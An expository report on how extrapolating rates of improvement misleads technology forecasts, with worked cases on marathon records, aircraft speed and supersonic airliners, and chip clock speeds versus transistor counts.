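# When Rates of Improvement Mislead in Technology Forecasting

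## How a forecast from the rate of improvement works

Technology forecasting means predicting what a machine, material or technique will be able to do, and by when. It became a structured discipline after the Second World War, when the United States government wanted to know which technologies would matter most to its armed forces. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) sorts the methods into expert judgement, trend extrapolation, models and scenarios. Extrapolation is the most mechanical. The forecaster collects past measurements of performance, fits a line or curve to them and extends it into the future.

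Forecasters often extrapolate rates of improvement to predict when a fast-improving performer will overtake one that is ahead but improving slowly or not at all. The one behind may be a new technology competing with an old one, or a computer program competing with a human worker. These forecasts have a mixed record. Some fast improvements stopped well short of the target, while others continued for decades despite repeated predictions of a slowdown.

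This report uses four terms throughout. The *level* is how good a technology is now on a stated measure. The *slope* is how fast that measure is improving, either by a fixed amount or by a fixed percentage per year. The *gap* is the distance between the present level and the level the technology has to overtake. The *crossing date* is when one technology's performance should overtake another's.

### Why look at the slope

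A forecaster who relies on the rate of improvement holds that the present level of a fast-moving technology is a poor guide to its future. Suppose a technology doubles in performance every year and today performs 1% as well as its rival. It will match the rival's current performance in under seven years, but a year before that it will still be only half as good. Anyone who judged it by its level would have dismissed it for nearly all that time.

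Engineers ran into obstacles in every year of the record, and the measured rate of improvement is the progress they made despite them. A sceptic who points to the next obstacle therefore needs some reason to think it is worse than the earlier ones.

Psychology also supports the argument, because people who extend exponential growth by intuition tend to guess far too low, an error called exponential growth bias. In 1975 William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series without calculating. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it. They extended the series at a steady rate of growth, but the rate was far too low. If the true series is y = e^(bx), the intuitive continuation is close to y = e^(βbx), and *Extrapolation of exponential time series is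 not enhanced by having more data* puts β typically below 0.2. At β = 0.2, a person who sees a quantity double every year extends it at about 15% a year. As that paper's title indicates, a longer series does not correct the error.

The same thing happened outside the laboratory in March 2020. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, roughly following a straight line through the curve of actual cases. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

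People's estimates of exponential growth depend heavily on how the growth is presented. *Intuition and exponential growth* describes an experiment on the spread of a disease in which some participants read that cases grew by 26% a day and others that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate. The correct answer was close to a million, but the median guess was 15,000 among those given the daily rate and 256,000 among those given the doubling time. On a chart with a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples rather than equal amounts, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found that people extend straight lines precisely and with little bias, so a logarithmic axis should help. It does, but it may overcorrect. In *Is my visualization better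 than yours?*, participants underestimated growth on the linear axis and overestimated it on the logarithmic one.

Laboratory studies provide solid evidence that people underestimate exponential growth while it lasts, but forecasters sometimes infer too much from them. The researchers chose an exponential function, so continued exponential growth was the right answer by construction. Forecasters do not know what function a real technology will follow, and the studies do not show how long any exponential growth will last.

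### The arithmetic of a crossing date

If both performers improve by fixed amounts, the calculation takes one line:

years until crossing = gap ÷ difference in slopes

The forecaster divides the gap between two scores by the difference in their rates of improvement, then adds the result to today's date to get the date when the scores will cross. Suppose a system scores 20 on a test where people score 80. If the system gains 10 points a year and people don't improve, it closes the 60-point gap in six years.

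The answer depends heavily on the unstated assumption that each future year will bring the same gain as the last. Suppose instead that the system gains 10 points next year, 8 the year after, then 6.4, with each gain 20% smaller than the one before. Forecasters call this a damped trend, and some use it as a standard method. The gains approach a total of 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 points, so the system, which starts at 20, approaches 70 and never reaches 80.

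The same two measurements can give different forecasts, depending on whether we extend the trend on a linear or a logarithmic axis. Suppose a system scored 10 last year and 20 this year, and the target is 80. A straight line on a linear axis adds 10 points a year, so the system reaches the target in six years. A straight line on a logarithmic axis doubles the score each year, so the system reaches 40 next year and 80 the year after, provided the test's maximum score is at least 80.

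| Assumption about future gains | Score after 1 year | Score after 2 years | Years until the score reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score doubles every year | 40 | 80 | 2 |
| 10 points every year | 30 | 40 | 6 |
| Each gain 10% smaller than the last | 30 | 39 | 9 |
| Each gain 15% smaller than the last | 30 | 38.5 | 15 |
| Each gain 20% smaller than the last | 30 | 38 | Never |

The lower four rows are troubling because their scores after two years are within two points of each other, a difference within the noise on most tests. Yet the system reaches 80 in six years, in fifteen, or never, depending on the row. The dividing line is where each gain is one-sixth smaller than the last. If the gains shrink any faster, the system never reaches 80.

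Longer records help to tell the curves apart. In the example, a score of 0 two years ago would favour the straight line, and a score of 5 would favour the doubling. The forecaster still has to choose a curve, and Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* that success depends on choosing a suitable one. Few published forecasts come with evidence that the choice was good. Tsai and colleagues assessed 327 articles in full and kept 25. To qualify, an article had to describe its methods and data clearly and score its forecasts against measurements not used to fit the curve.

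The formula is also unreliable when the two slopes are close together, because it divides by the difference between them, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in that number. In 2004 Andrew Tatem and colleagues fitted straight lines to the winning times of men and women in the Olympic 100 metres, where women had been improving only slightly faster than men. Scientific American reported their central estimate, that the lines would cross at the 2156 Games, with a margin of error from 2064 to 2788.

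### The S-curve

Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach some ceiling. Plotted over time this makes an S-curve, or sigmoid. The best-known version, the logistic curve, comes from a simple rule about growth:

growth per year = r × y × (1 − y/K)

Here y is the present level, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate when y is far below K. The last factor, 1 − y/K, slows growth as y approaches the ceiling. When y is 1% of K, the factor is 0.99 and growth is almost exactly exponential. The factor falls to 0.9 at 10% of K and to 0.5 at half of K, where the curve reaches its inflection point. After that, the yearly gain shrinks in absolute terms as well as in percentage terms.

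The early part of an S-curve is therefore very nearly exponential, so early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. For example, three quantities might all start at 1 and at first roughly double each year. The first is a pure exponential, the second has a ceiling of 1,000 and the third has a ceiling of 100. After three years they are at 8, 7.9 and 7.5, and a forecaster with slightly noisy measurements from those years could not tell them apart. After ten years they are at 1,024, 506 and 91.

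Critics of exponential forecasts like to point out that no growth goes on forever. That is true, and it does not supply a date. Someone who draws an S-curve has to put the ceiling somewhere, and a common mistake is to put today at the halfway mark when the technology is still near the bottom. An exponential fit has the wrong shape in the long run and may serve perfectly well for the next few years. Which of the two errors costs more depends on where the ceiling lies, and to locate it the forecaster needs some knowledge of what is producing the growth. (Researchers who fit curves to AI data are having this same dispute.)

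### A crossing forecast in full: the marathon

In January 1992 the physiologists Brian Whipp and Susan Ward published a letter in *Nature* that applied the argument to running records. Cherry's *Will women soon outrun men?* reprints the letter for statistics students alongside later records. For each decade of the twentieth century, Whipp and Ward converted the world records at the standard Olympic distances from 200 metres to the marathon into average speeds in metres per minute. For women, they had enough data only for the marathon and, from the 1920s on, for distances up to 1,500 metres. They fitted a straight line to each series.

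Men's running speeds had risen by 5.69 to 7.57 metres per minute per decade at distances shorter than the marathon, and by 9.18 in the marathon. Women's had risen by 14.04 to 17.86 at distances up to 1,500 metres, and by 37.75 in the marathon, four times the men's rate. When Whipp and Ward extended the trend lines, the men's and women's lines for the marathon met in 1998, at a time of 2:01:59. The lines for the shorter races met in the first half of the twenty-first century.

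They acknowledged that none of the women who then held these records could have met the men's qualifying standard for the 1992 Olympics, but they based their argument on the slope, writing that "it is the rates of improvement that are so strikingly different". They also admitted that extrapolation had its pitfalls, and that a slowdown would become apparent only later. *Track & battlefield* (1997) cites a poll from just before the 1996 Olympics in which 66% agreed that top female athletes would one day beat top males, and calls the letter the most highly publicised scientific study in support of that belief.

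In 1998 the women's marathon record fell by 19 seconds, to 2:20:47, and the men's record fell to 2:06:05. The two records were predicted to cross that year at 2:01:59. Men did not reach that time until 2018, and women have not reached it yet. If the women's record had kept falling at the predicted rate, it would be about an hour and 33 minutes in 2026.

The women's marathon record is actually 2:09:56, which Ruth Chepngetich ran in 2024. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026) describes that mark as clouded by the three-year doping ban she received in 2025. The men's record is Sabastian Sawe's 1:59:30 from April 2026, and World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026) confirms it along with a separate women's record of 2:15:41 for races without men. Using the faster of the two women's marks, men are now 8.7% faster, compared with 11.2% when the letter appeared. The marathon gap has therefore narrowed, but at roughly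 one-twentieth of the forecast pace. Across the Olympic running events as a whole, the gap between men's and women's records did not narrow. Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, puts the average at 10.2% in January 1990 and 11.2% in January 2024, or 10.7% counting marathons that women ran with male pacemakers.

The same pattern appears in a broader comparison, which a few exceptional runners are less likely to distort than world records. The Los Angeles Times article *In Running, ‘La Difference’ May Be Genetic, Study Suggests* described a study by Sparling and colleagues of the world's 100 best men and 100 best women from 1980 to 1996. Men were about 11% faster in both the 1,500 metres and the marathon, and the gap hardly changed over that period.

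The women's slope had been so steep mostly because women had only recently been able to compete. Rohrer ties the fast gains of the 1970s and early 1980s to new chances to race and to earn money from it, and notes that progress slowed abruptly in the 1980s. Sparling and colleagues, in *The gender difference in distance running performance has plateaued* (1998), add that women's opportunities to train and compete had since come close to men's, and they expect the remaining difference to persist for biological reasons. Their study measured the plateau but did not test its causes, so the explanation is an inference, though a well-supported one. On this account, part of the 1970 gap came from a lack of opportunity and could close quickly, while the rest came from physiology and could hardly close at all. The slope reflected how fast the first part was closing, but Whipp and Ward applied it to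 the whole gap. The National Research Council warns more generally that extrapolation can work well but becomes unreliable when the forces that produced the trend change.

These forecasts also depended on the choice of scale. Whipp and Ward assumed that speed rises linearly, while Tatem and colleagues assumed that finishing time falls linearly. Rohrer points out that these assumptions cannot both be true, because speed is distance divided by time. The two forecasts therefore contradict each other even where they agree that women will win.

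Old data may be enough to explain the forecast in the 1992 letter, though Rohrer attributes most such forecasts to researcher bias. The record books that Whipp and Ward cite date from 1986 and 1987, and a series with one point per decade cannot show a slowdown that began a few years before its end. Checking the current record would have revealed the slowdown. Their line for women, traced back from the crossing point, passes near 2:11 in January 1992, but the actual record then was 2:21:06, set in April 1985. The formula gives a crossing in late 2003 if it uses the actual records from that month and Whipp and Ward's slopes. It gives no crossing with slopes from 1985 to 1992, because the men's record improved by 22 seconds in those years and the women's did not change. Seven years without a new women's record are weak evidence of a ceiling, though, because records improve in jumps. The women's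 record set in 2003 stood for sixteen years, and then women broke the record three times in five years.

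## Aircraft speed: a trend that stopped

Checking up-to-date records would have exposed the mistake in the marathon forecast, but it would not have helped with aircraft. In the decade to 1965, the official air speed record grew by about 10% a year, faster than its long-run average. It rose by only 6% in total over the next eleven years and has not risen since.

### The record from 1906 to 1976

The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, which certifies aviation records, recognised its first speed record in November 1906, when Alberto Santos-Dumont flew at 26 miles per hour (mph) in Paris. The current record dates from July 1976, when a US Air Force crew flew an SR-71 reconnaissance jet at 2,193 mph.

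| Period | Record at start and end (mph) | Growth per year | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–1913 | 26 to 127 | 26% | Piston engine and propeller |
| 1913–1923 | 127 to 267 | 8% | Piston engine and propeller |
| 1923–1934 | 267 to 441 | 5% | Piston engine and propeller, mostly seaplanes |
| 1934–1939 | 441 to 469 | 1.4% | Piston engine and propeller |
| 1939–1945 | 469 to 606 | 4% | Change to jets |
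| 1945–1953 | 606 to 755 | 3% | Jets near the speed of sound |
| 1953–1959 | 755 to 1,526 | 12% | Supersonic jets |
| 1959–1965 | 1,526 to 2,070 | 6% | Supersonic jets |
| 1965–1976 | 2,070 to 2,193 | 0.5% | Supersonic jets |
| 1976–2026 | 2,193 | 0% | No new record |

From 1906 to 1965, the speed record grew by an average of 7.8% a year, doubling about every nine years. Anyone who extended that rate from 1965 would have expected a record of 4,800 mph by the time of the SR-71's flight, and about 210,000 mph today.

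### Several S-curves in one trend

Piston-engined aeroplanes gained about 15 mph a year from 1906 to 1934, then only 6 mph a year until 1939. Air resistance rises roughly with the square of speed, so the power needed to overcome it rises with the cube. A plane therefore needs about eight times the power to fly twice as fast at the same height. Propellers also lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound. The 1939 piston record stood for thirty years, and the fastest a piston-engined plane has flown in level flight since then is 532 mph, which a modified wartime fighter reached in 2017, a gain of 13% in 78 years.

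Some engineers foresaw this limit well before the record flattened. In 1928, when the record was 319 mph, a British air force cadet named Frank Whittle reasoned that aircraft could exceed 500 mph in the thin air of the stratosphere, but not with piston engines and propellers. He later developed a jet engine. Jets have held the official record since 1945, but their progress also slowed as they neared the speed of sound, about 760 mph at sea level and 660 mph at high altitude, where drag climbs steeply. Once designers found ways to overcome this drag, progress was very fast for a few years, and in March 1956 a single flight raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph. Jets therefore produced two S-curves, one on each side of the speed of sound.

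Rocket planes don't fit the pattern in which each technology takes over from the last, because they flew in the same years as jets and were much faster. The official speed record excludes them. A German pilot secretly reached 624 mph in a rocket plane in 1941, four years before the first official jet record. American test pilots passed Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound) in 1953. Three years later Mel Apt passed Mach 3 and died when his plane went out of control, as Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* recounts. In 1967 the X-15 reached 4,519 mph, which is still the record for a rocket plane. A chart of aircraft speed can look smooth or broken depending on which of these aircraft the analyst plots.

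### The Air Force curve and orbital flight

In 1953 members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted speed against time to persuade colleagues that space flight was near. They reportedly used the curve to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth's gravity for good, shortly afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 and sent a probe past the Moon in January 1959, so both forecasts were close.

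The evidence for them, though, is a later retelling by G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer who worked closely with a former chief of that office. Stine described the curve in the 1961 essay "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", excerpted as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961). By then the forecast had come true, and people rarely retell failed forecasts.

Extrapolating from aircraft speeds in late 1953 would not have predicted the first satellite launch in 1957. The official speed record stood at 755 mph at the end of October 1953, after average growth of 7.5% a year since 1906. At that rate, aircraft would have reached the roughly 17,500 mph needed for low orbit in 1997. Starting instead from the rocket planes, which passed Mach 2 in November 1953, gives a date around 1990. Those planes would have had to nearly double their speed every year to reach orbital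 speed by late 1957.

The Air Force must have put missiles on the curve, or assumed that they would take over from aircraft. Stine describes such a switch, with the aeroplane's speed levelling off as the ballistic vehicle arrives. The German V-2 missile had already flown at about 3,500 mph during the war. By 1946 American engineers had worked out what it would take to put a satellite into orbit, based on the exhaust velocity of rockets and the share of their weight that was propellant. Anyone who knew of that work had reason to expect orbital flight without drawing a trend line.

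The timing of the first satellite launches probably had more to do with plans both superpowers announced in 1955 than with any regularity in the history of transport. Both planned to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that opened in July 1957. The forecasters were right to expect a change of vehicle, and they knew which vehicle it would be.

### Stine's forecast of near-infinite speed

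Stine extended the same curve without knowing what the next vehicle would be. He plotted horses, ships, trains, aeroplanes and rockets together and noticed that each had "finally leveled off" at a practical limit before something faster replaced it. He concluded that the combined curve would keep getting steeper and that "manned vehicles will be able to achieve near-infinite speeds by 1982", a forecast he worried might be too cautious.

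In Stine's figures, trains went from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905, doubling in speed about every 20 years. Aeroplanes went from 30 mph in 1903 to 500 mph in the late 1930s, doubling about every nine years. Reaching orbital speed in 1961 took five more doublings, at less than five years each. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time and never becomes infinite. But if each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. For example, doublings that take 8 years, then 4, then 2, then 1 and so on all finish within 16 years.

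Stine admitted he had no idea how anyone would reach such speeds. He inferred from the curve alone that "a true scientific breakthrough of major importance" must be coming within twenty years. The argument fails because engineers' past success in finding faster vehicles gives some reason to expect another, but does not guarantee that one is physically possible. The speed of light was a well-known obstacle in 1961. Damien Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, dismisses the trends as "idle curves" that link four or five unrelated histories. When Broderick asked him about the essay in the 1990s, Stine replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

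Stine's view was understandable because forecasts of space flight had been far too slow. Soon after Sputnik, he had guessed that a person would orbit the Earth in 1967, but Yuri Gagarin did so in April 1961. The director of a leading planetarium had put the first trip to the Moon around 2000, but astronauts landed there in 1969. Stine corrected for this error just as the trend was about to end. The Apollo crews of 1969 reached about 24,800 mph, and nobody has travelled much faster since.

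### How many supersonic airliners?

Governments and manufacturers extrapolated more cautiously, expecting passengers to move to supersonic aircraft as they had earlier moved from propellers to jets. President Kennedy committed the United States to a supersonic transport, or SST, in June 1963. Britain and France had already agreed to build Concorde.

Forecasters expected high demand for supersonic transports (SSTs). *The Supersonic Transport – The Sonic Boom and You*, written around 1967 by Powers and Power, two staff members of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), put the potential market at up to 1,200 aircraft and called such estimates conservative. According to a later account by FlightGlobal, a forecast presented at a 1967 industry conference was for 1,250 aircraft between 1972 and 1978. Many people at Boeing expected the SST to take the new 747's passengers, so the company made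 the 747 wide enough to carry two shipping containers side by side as a freighter.

By July 1970 the official American forecast was 500 US-built supersonic transports (SSTs), which assumed that they could not fly supersonically over land. William Magruder, who ran the programme, expected even this to "prove to be low". Magruder (1970) argued in *The SST and the Good Earth*, and in a speech the next day, that an SST could do twice the work of a 747 because it flew three times as fast with two-thirds of the seats. He also appealed to the trend, saying that "the faster way has been the preferred way throughout the history of transportation".

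An official study in August 1965 came much closer. A Pentagon task force under the economist Stephen Enke estimated that American manufacturers would sell only about 100 SSTs by 1985 if governments restricted their routes because of noise. Horwitch (1982), in *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program*, found the estimate in government archives. Even this estimate was too high. Congress ended the American programme in 1971 before Boeing had finished a prototype, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service.

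By October 1966 airlines had tentatively reserved 64 Concordes, but these orders overstated demand. Pan American and TWA were each afraid of being the only airline without a Concorde. Pan American's president described his airline's orders to officials as "a sort of an insurance program" in case the American plane was late, and TWA's president said that his company "would love to skip the Concorde".

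### Why the record stopped

Heat made each further gain in speed more expensive. A fast aircraft compresses the air in front of it and so warms it. The temperature of air brought to rest against the aircraft is

T × (1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number. At the altitudes where these aircraft cruise, this works out at about 150°C for Mach 2.2, 260°C for Mach 2.7 and 420°C for the SR-71's Mach 3.3. Concorde's designers could still use aluminium. Boeing's SST was to cruise at Mach 2.7, which required titanium, a costlier metal that is harder to work.

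Heat and drag still allowed speeds above 2,193 mph. The X-15 flew twice as fast, though only for minutes at a time. An uncrewed ramjet vehicle had already reached 2,881 mph in the 1950s, although Scott Alexander's essay on AI trends, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, treats the SR-71's speed as the limit of ramjets, engines that use forward motion to compress the incoming air. The military had less and less reason to pay for a faster crewed aircraft, because ballistic missiles could deliver a warhead sooner than any bomber and satellites could photograph territory that was dangerous to fly over. In this sense rockets replaced the jet, but their speeds do not count towards the aircraft record.

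Airlines had no such substitute, and their obstacle was cost. In *The Supersonic Transport*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) cite testimony that the American SST would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a 747. They also point out that Magruder left fuel, range, cargo and time on the ground out of his productivity comparison. An SST takes as long as any other plane to load, taxi and refuel, so tripling the cruising speed does not triple the number of trips.

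Noise made the economics worse. Throughout its supersonic flight, an aircraft drags a shock wave along the ground, which people across a strip tens of miles wide hear as a boom. Heavier planes make louder booms, but Powers and Power explain that weight was probably the hardest thing to reduce, because a heavier plane carries more passengers and earns more money. Kennedy's proposal called for an aircraft of 350,000 pounds with a boom of less than 1.5 pounds per square foot in cruise. By 1969 the design weighed 750,000 pounds and its expected boom was 2 pounds per square foot. Boeing could not make the plane quieter without raising its cost per seat. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land (Dourado and Hammond 2016, *Make America Boom Again*), which removed many of the routes that might have paid for a large fleet.

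### What an observer could have seen in 1965

Much of this was public or officially known by 1965. Engineers understood the heating, and Kennedy's proposal specified speeds that ruled out aluminium. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates the proposal used, had concluded that "there is no economic justification for an SST program". Kennedy warned Congress in 1963 that the project might fail because of technology, economics or sonic booms.

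In a five-month experiment in 1964, the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day, averaging 1.3 pounds per square foot. Primack and von Hippel report that by the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but an airline that needed to cross the whole country had to worry about the remaining 27%. More than 15,000 people had complained, and nearly 5,000 had filed claims for damage.

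Economic objections to faster aircraft had a poor record. Magruder quoted an airline president who in 1953 had called the jet too expensive to run and unsuited to very long flights. Five years later, commercial jets were crossing the United States. A sensible person in 1965 could have expected the complaints about the SST to prove wrong too. But the case against the SST was stronger, because even engines that saved fuel would not eliminate the sonic boom. SST supporters also cited the air force's routine supersonic flights, although Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* notes that those jets were far smaller and usually went supersonic only in short bursts.

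Other causes were not yet visible in 1965. Organised opposition to the sonic boom began in 1967, Boeing abandoned its swing-wing design in 1968, and oil prices soared in 1973. The speed record showed no sign of slowing, having just risen by a quarter in under three years. An observer in 1965 had good reason to doubt the airliner forecasts, but much weaker reason to say that the record would soon stop rising.

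### Concorde and its would-be successors

Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, mainly for British Airways and Air France. It was a technical success. In February 1996 one flew from New York to London in under three hours, at an average of 1,249 mph. Yet no airline replaced it with another supersonic plane, and airliners today cruise at about the same speed as the jets of 1960.

Several projects aim to revive supersonic travel. In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew its small XB-1 test aircraft faster than sound, and that June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. NASA's X-59, whose long, thin shape should soften the sonic boom to a thump, first flew in October 2025. Boom plans an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers that would cruise at Mach 1.7, which is slower than Concorde.

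## Computer chips: clock speed stalled while transistor counts rose

Aircraft speed was a single measure that stopped rising, whereas chipmakers had several measures of progress, which rose together for about thirty years before diverging. One was the number of transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's computing. Another was clock speed, the number of cycles per second that pace the work, measured in megahertz (millions, MHz) or gigahertz (billions, GHz). In 2001 Intel, then the largest chipmaker, expected its processors to have a billion transistors and a clock speed of at least 20 GHz by 2010. They reached a billion transistors on time, but clock speed had stalled just below 4 GHz in 2004.

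### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most complex chips had doubled every year. The largest chip on his chart had 50 to 60 components. Moore (1995) recalled in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that the points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and that he extended the line to forecast a thousandfold increase over ten years. One memory chip reached the forecast 65,000 components by 1975, but the Electrochemical Society notes that it used a technology well outside the mainstream. Components had actually been doubling about every 17 months.

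In 1975 Moore attributed the growth in components per chip to larger chips, smaller features, and cleverer packing of components. According to Semiconductor Digest, he expected the gains from better packing to end within four or five years, and forecast that the doubling time would then lengthen to two years. The forecast was accurate. Patrick Gelsinger (2001), an Intel executive, reported in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* that the transistor count of Intel's new processor designs had doubled every 1.96 years since 1971. Moore's law now usually means a doubling every two years. Later researchers turned it into a statistical model with error bars.

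### Dennard scaling

Moore's law covers only how many transistors fit on a chip. Whether they can also run faster without overheating is a separate question, which Robert Dennard's team at IBM took up in 1974. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, gave rules for shrinking a transistor, in which its dimensions and its voltage fall in the same proportion. The consequences follow from a simple product:

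power per unit area = transistors per unit area × energy per switch × switches per second

If engineers make every dimension of a transistor 30% smaller, about twice as many fit into the same area, and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast. The chip can then do nearly three times as much switching (2 × 1.4). The energy per switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by 30% along with size. If the voltage also falls by 30%, the energy per switch drops to 0.7 × 0.7², or about 35% of what it was. The chip therefore gives off about the same heat as before, since 2 × 1.4 × 0.35 is about 1.

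| After a 30% shrink | Voltage falls by 30% | Same voltage, faster clock | Same voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.35 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

The number of transistors doubles in every column, so Moore's law could continue after Dennard scaling ended. A chipmaker who can't lower the voltage can still print smaller transistors. But if the clock also speeds up, heat per unit area doubles with each generation. Heat per unit area rises even at a constant clock speed, so designers have to save power in other ways, such as leaving parts of the chip idle.

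### How leakage stopped the clock

Intel's Pentium 4 ran at 1.7 volts in 2000. Within a few years, chip voltages across the industry had stopped falling, at about 1 volt.

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. To keep a transistor fast at a lower voltage, designers have to lower the threshold too. But a transistor below its threshold still leaks current, and this leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt that designers take off the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 volts therefore multiplies the leakage by about a hundred. Leakage was once small enough to ignore, but by the mid-2000s it made up a large part of a fast chip's power, and lowering the voltage any further would have increased leakage power by more than it reduced switching power. Making transistors smaller doesn't help, because the tenfold rate depends on temperature,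 not on the transistor's size. Dennard and colleagues had already noted in 1974 that this part of the transistor's behaviour would not scale.

Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), this became a problem when the layer was thinner than about seven atoms. The insulators in Intel's experimental transistors of 2001 were three atomic layers thick. In November 2001, Intel announced an insulator made of a different material that cut this leakage by a factor of more than 10,000 (Intel, 2001), and Intel (2007) described the first processors to use new gate materials. The new insulator allowed transistors to keep shrinking, but clock speeds did not start climbing again because the leakage below the threshold remained.

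### Intel's forecasts and the industry roadmap

On 11 December 2000, three weeks after launching the 1.5 GHz Pentium 4, Intel announced an experimental transistor and promised "microprocessors containing more than 400 million transistors, running at 10 gigahertz" within five to ten years (press release preserved in Miller, 2000, *Intels 30 nanometer(s) transistor*). In February 2001 Gelsinger told a chip designers' conference that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and "operate at 20 to 30GHz". That June Intel (2001) promised a billion transistors "running at speeds approaching 20 gigahertz" in about 2007. By December its forecast for 2007 was 20 to 25 GHz, according to Route Fifty's *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (2001).

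These forecasts already assumed that growth would slow. Clock speed had risen fiftyfold in the previous decade, or 48% a year. At that rate, the Pentium 4's successors would have reached 75 GHz in 2010. Gelsinger's range implied growth of only 30% to 35% a year.

The industry's joint forecast allowed for a much larger slowdown. More than 800 experts from five regions contributed to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), which projected that clock speed would grow by an average of 21% a year until 2016. The table compares its projections with the highest speed any Intel desktop chip had reached by each date.

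| Year | Roadmap projection (GHz) | Fastest Intel desktop chip so far (GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2004 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 4.0 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 4.4 |
| 2024 | none | 6.2 |

Even this comparison overstates the gain in speed, because the Pentium 4 of 2004 could sustain 3.8 GHz, while the figures from 2010 onwards are for short bursts. The 6.2 GHz chip has a base speed of 3.2 GHz. Counting bursts, the record rose by 2.5% a year between 2004 and 2024. A desktop chip that Intel's rival AMD released in January 2026 peaks at 5.6 GHz. IBM's mainframe processors, which have more expensive cooling, ran at 5.5 GHz in 2012 and again in 2025.

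The roadmap was off by 5% after three years and by a factor of more than six after fifteen. The 1999 edition had also been accurate over the short range. Design & Reuse (2001) reported that chipmakers were reaching the 2.1 GHz it had projected for that year. A forecaster who checked the roadmap against results in 2001, or even in 2004, would have found nothing wrong with it.

The roadmap's clock speed projections depended on its voltage projections, which fell from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.7 in 2007 and 0.4 in 2016. Because switching energy varies with the square of voltage, a chip stuck at 1 volt uses about six times as much energy per switch as one at 0.4 volts. Anyone who followed voltage through the early 2000s would have had reason to doubt the clock speed projections while clock speeds were still rising.

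The ITRS contributors warned that their numbers were targets, that there was no known way to manufacture chips that met many of them, and that treating them as sure to happen "would be a serious mistake". Some readers still treated them as certain. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), lists the roadmap's projections as its data for 2001 to 2016. The roadmap's editors cut the projected growth in clock speed to about 8% a year in 2007, three years after the stall, and later to about 4%.

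### What Intel knew about power

Intel's engineers knew that heat was a problem. In the talk that ended with a forecast of 20 to 30 GHz, Gelsinger extended existing trends to 2008 and found that processors would need "prohibitively large" amounts of power. He concluded that "business as usual" could not continue and recommended putting several processors on one chip, as the industry did a few years later.

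Gerald Marcyk, who ran Intel's components research, was less worried at first. *Intel Claims World's Smallest, Fastest Transistor*, a June 2001 Reuters story by Martell, reports him as saying that processors in 2007 would use less power than those of 2001 because smaller transistors need less. This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, had been a sound rule for decades. By November Marcyk was calling power and heat "the biggest issues for this decade", though Intel still hoped to offer ten times the speed with no increase in power.

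Intel may have been confident partly because it had been too cautious before. In 1989 its engineers forecast that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 MHz. The Pentium 4 had 42 million and ran at 1,500 MHz. Gelsinger recalled this underestimate in 2001 and made the new forecast "boldly", "as was the case in 1989". Like Stine with space flight, Intel corrected for an old error just before the trend broke. In 2010 its top desktop processor had 1.17 billion transistors and a base speed of 3.3 GHz. Both of Intel's transistor forecasts were within a fifth of the actual count, but its clock speed forecast was six times too low in 1989 and at least six times too high in 2001.

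The roadmap also erred in the other direction, by forecasting a slowdown in transistor counts too early. It projected that the number of transistors in a processor would double only every three years after 2001. But until 2014, Intel kept introducing a new manufacturing generation about every two years, each with roughly twice the transistor density of the last.

### Computing power was several measures

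How someone measured "computing power" hardly mattered until about 2004, because transistor counts, clock speed and program speed were all rising fast, but it mattered a great deal afterwards. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 consists of two joined chips with 104 billion transistors each. From the Pentium 4 to Blackwell, the number of transistors per chip doubled about every 2.1 years. The number per unit of area doubled about every 2.6 years, since each Blackwell chip is nearly four times as large as the Pentium 4. Clock speed doubled only twice over the same period.

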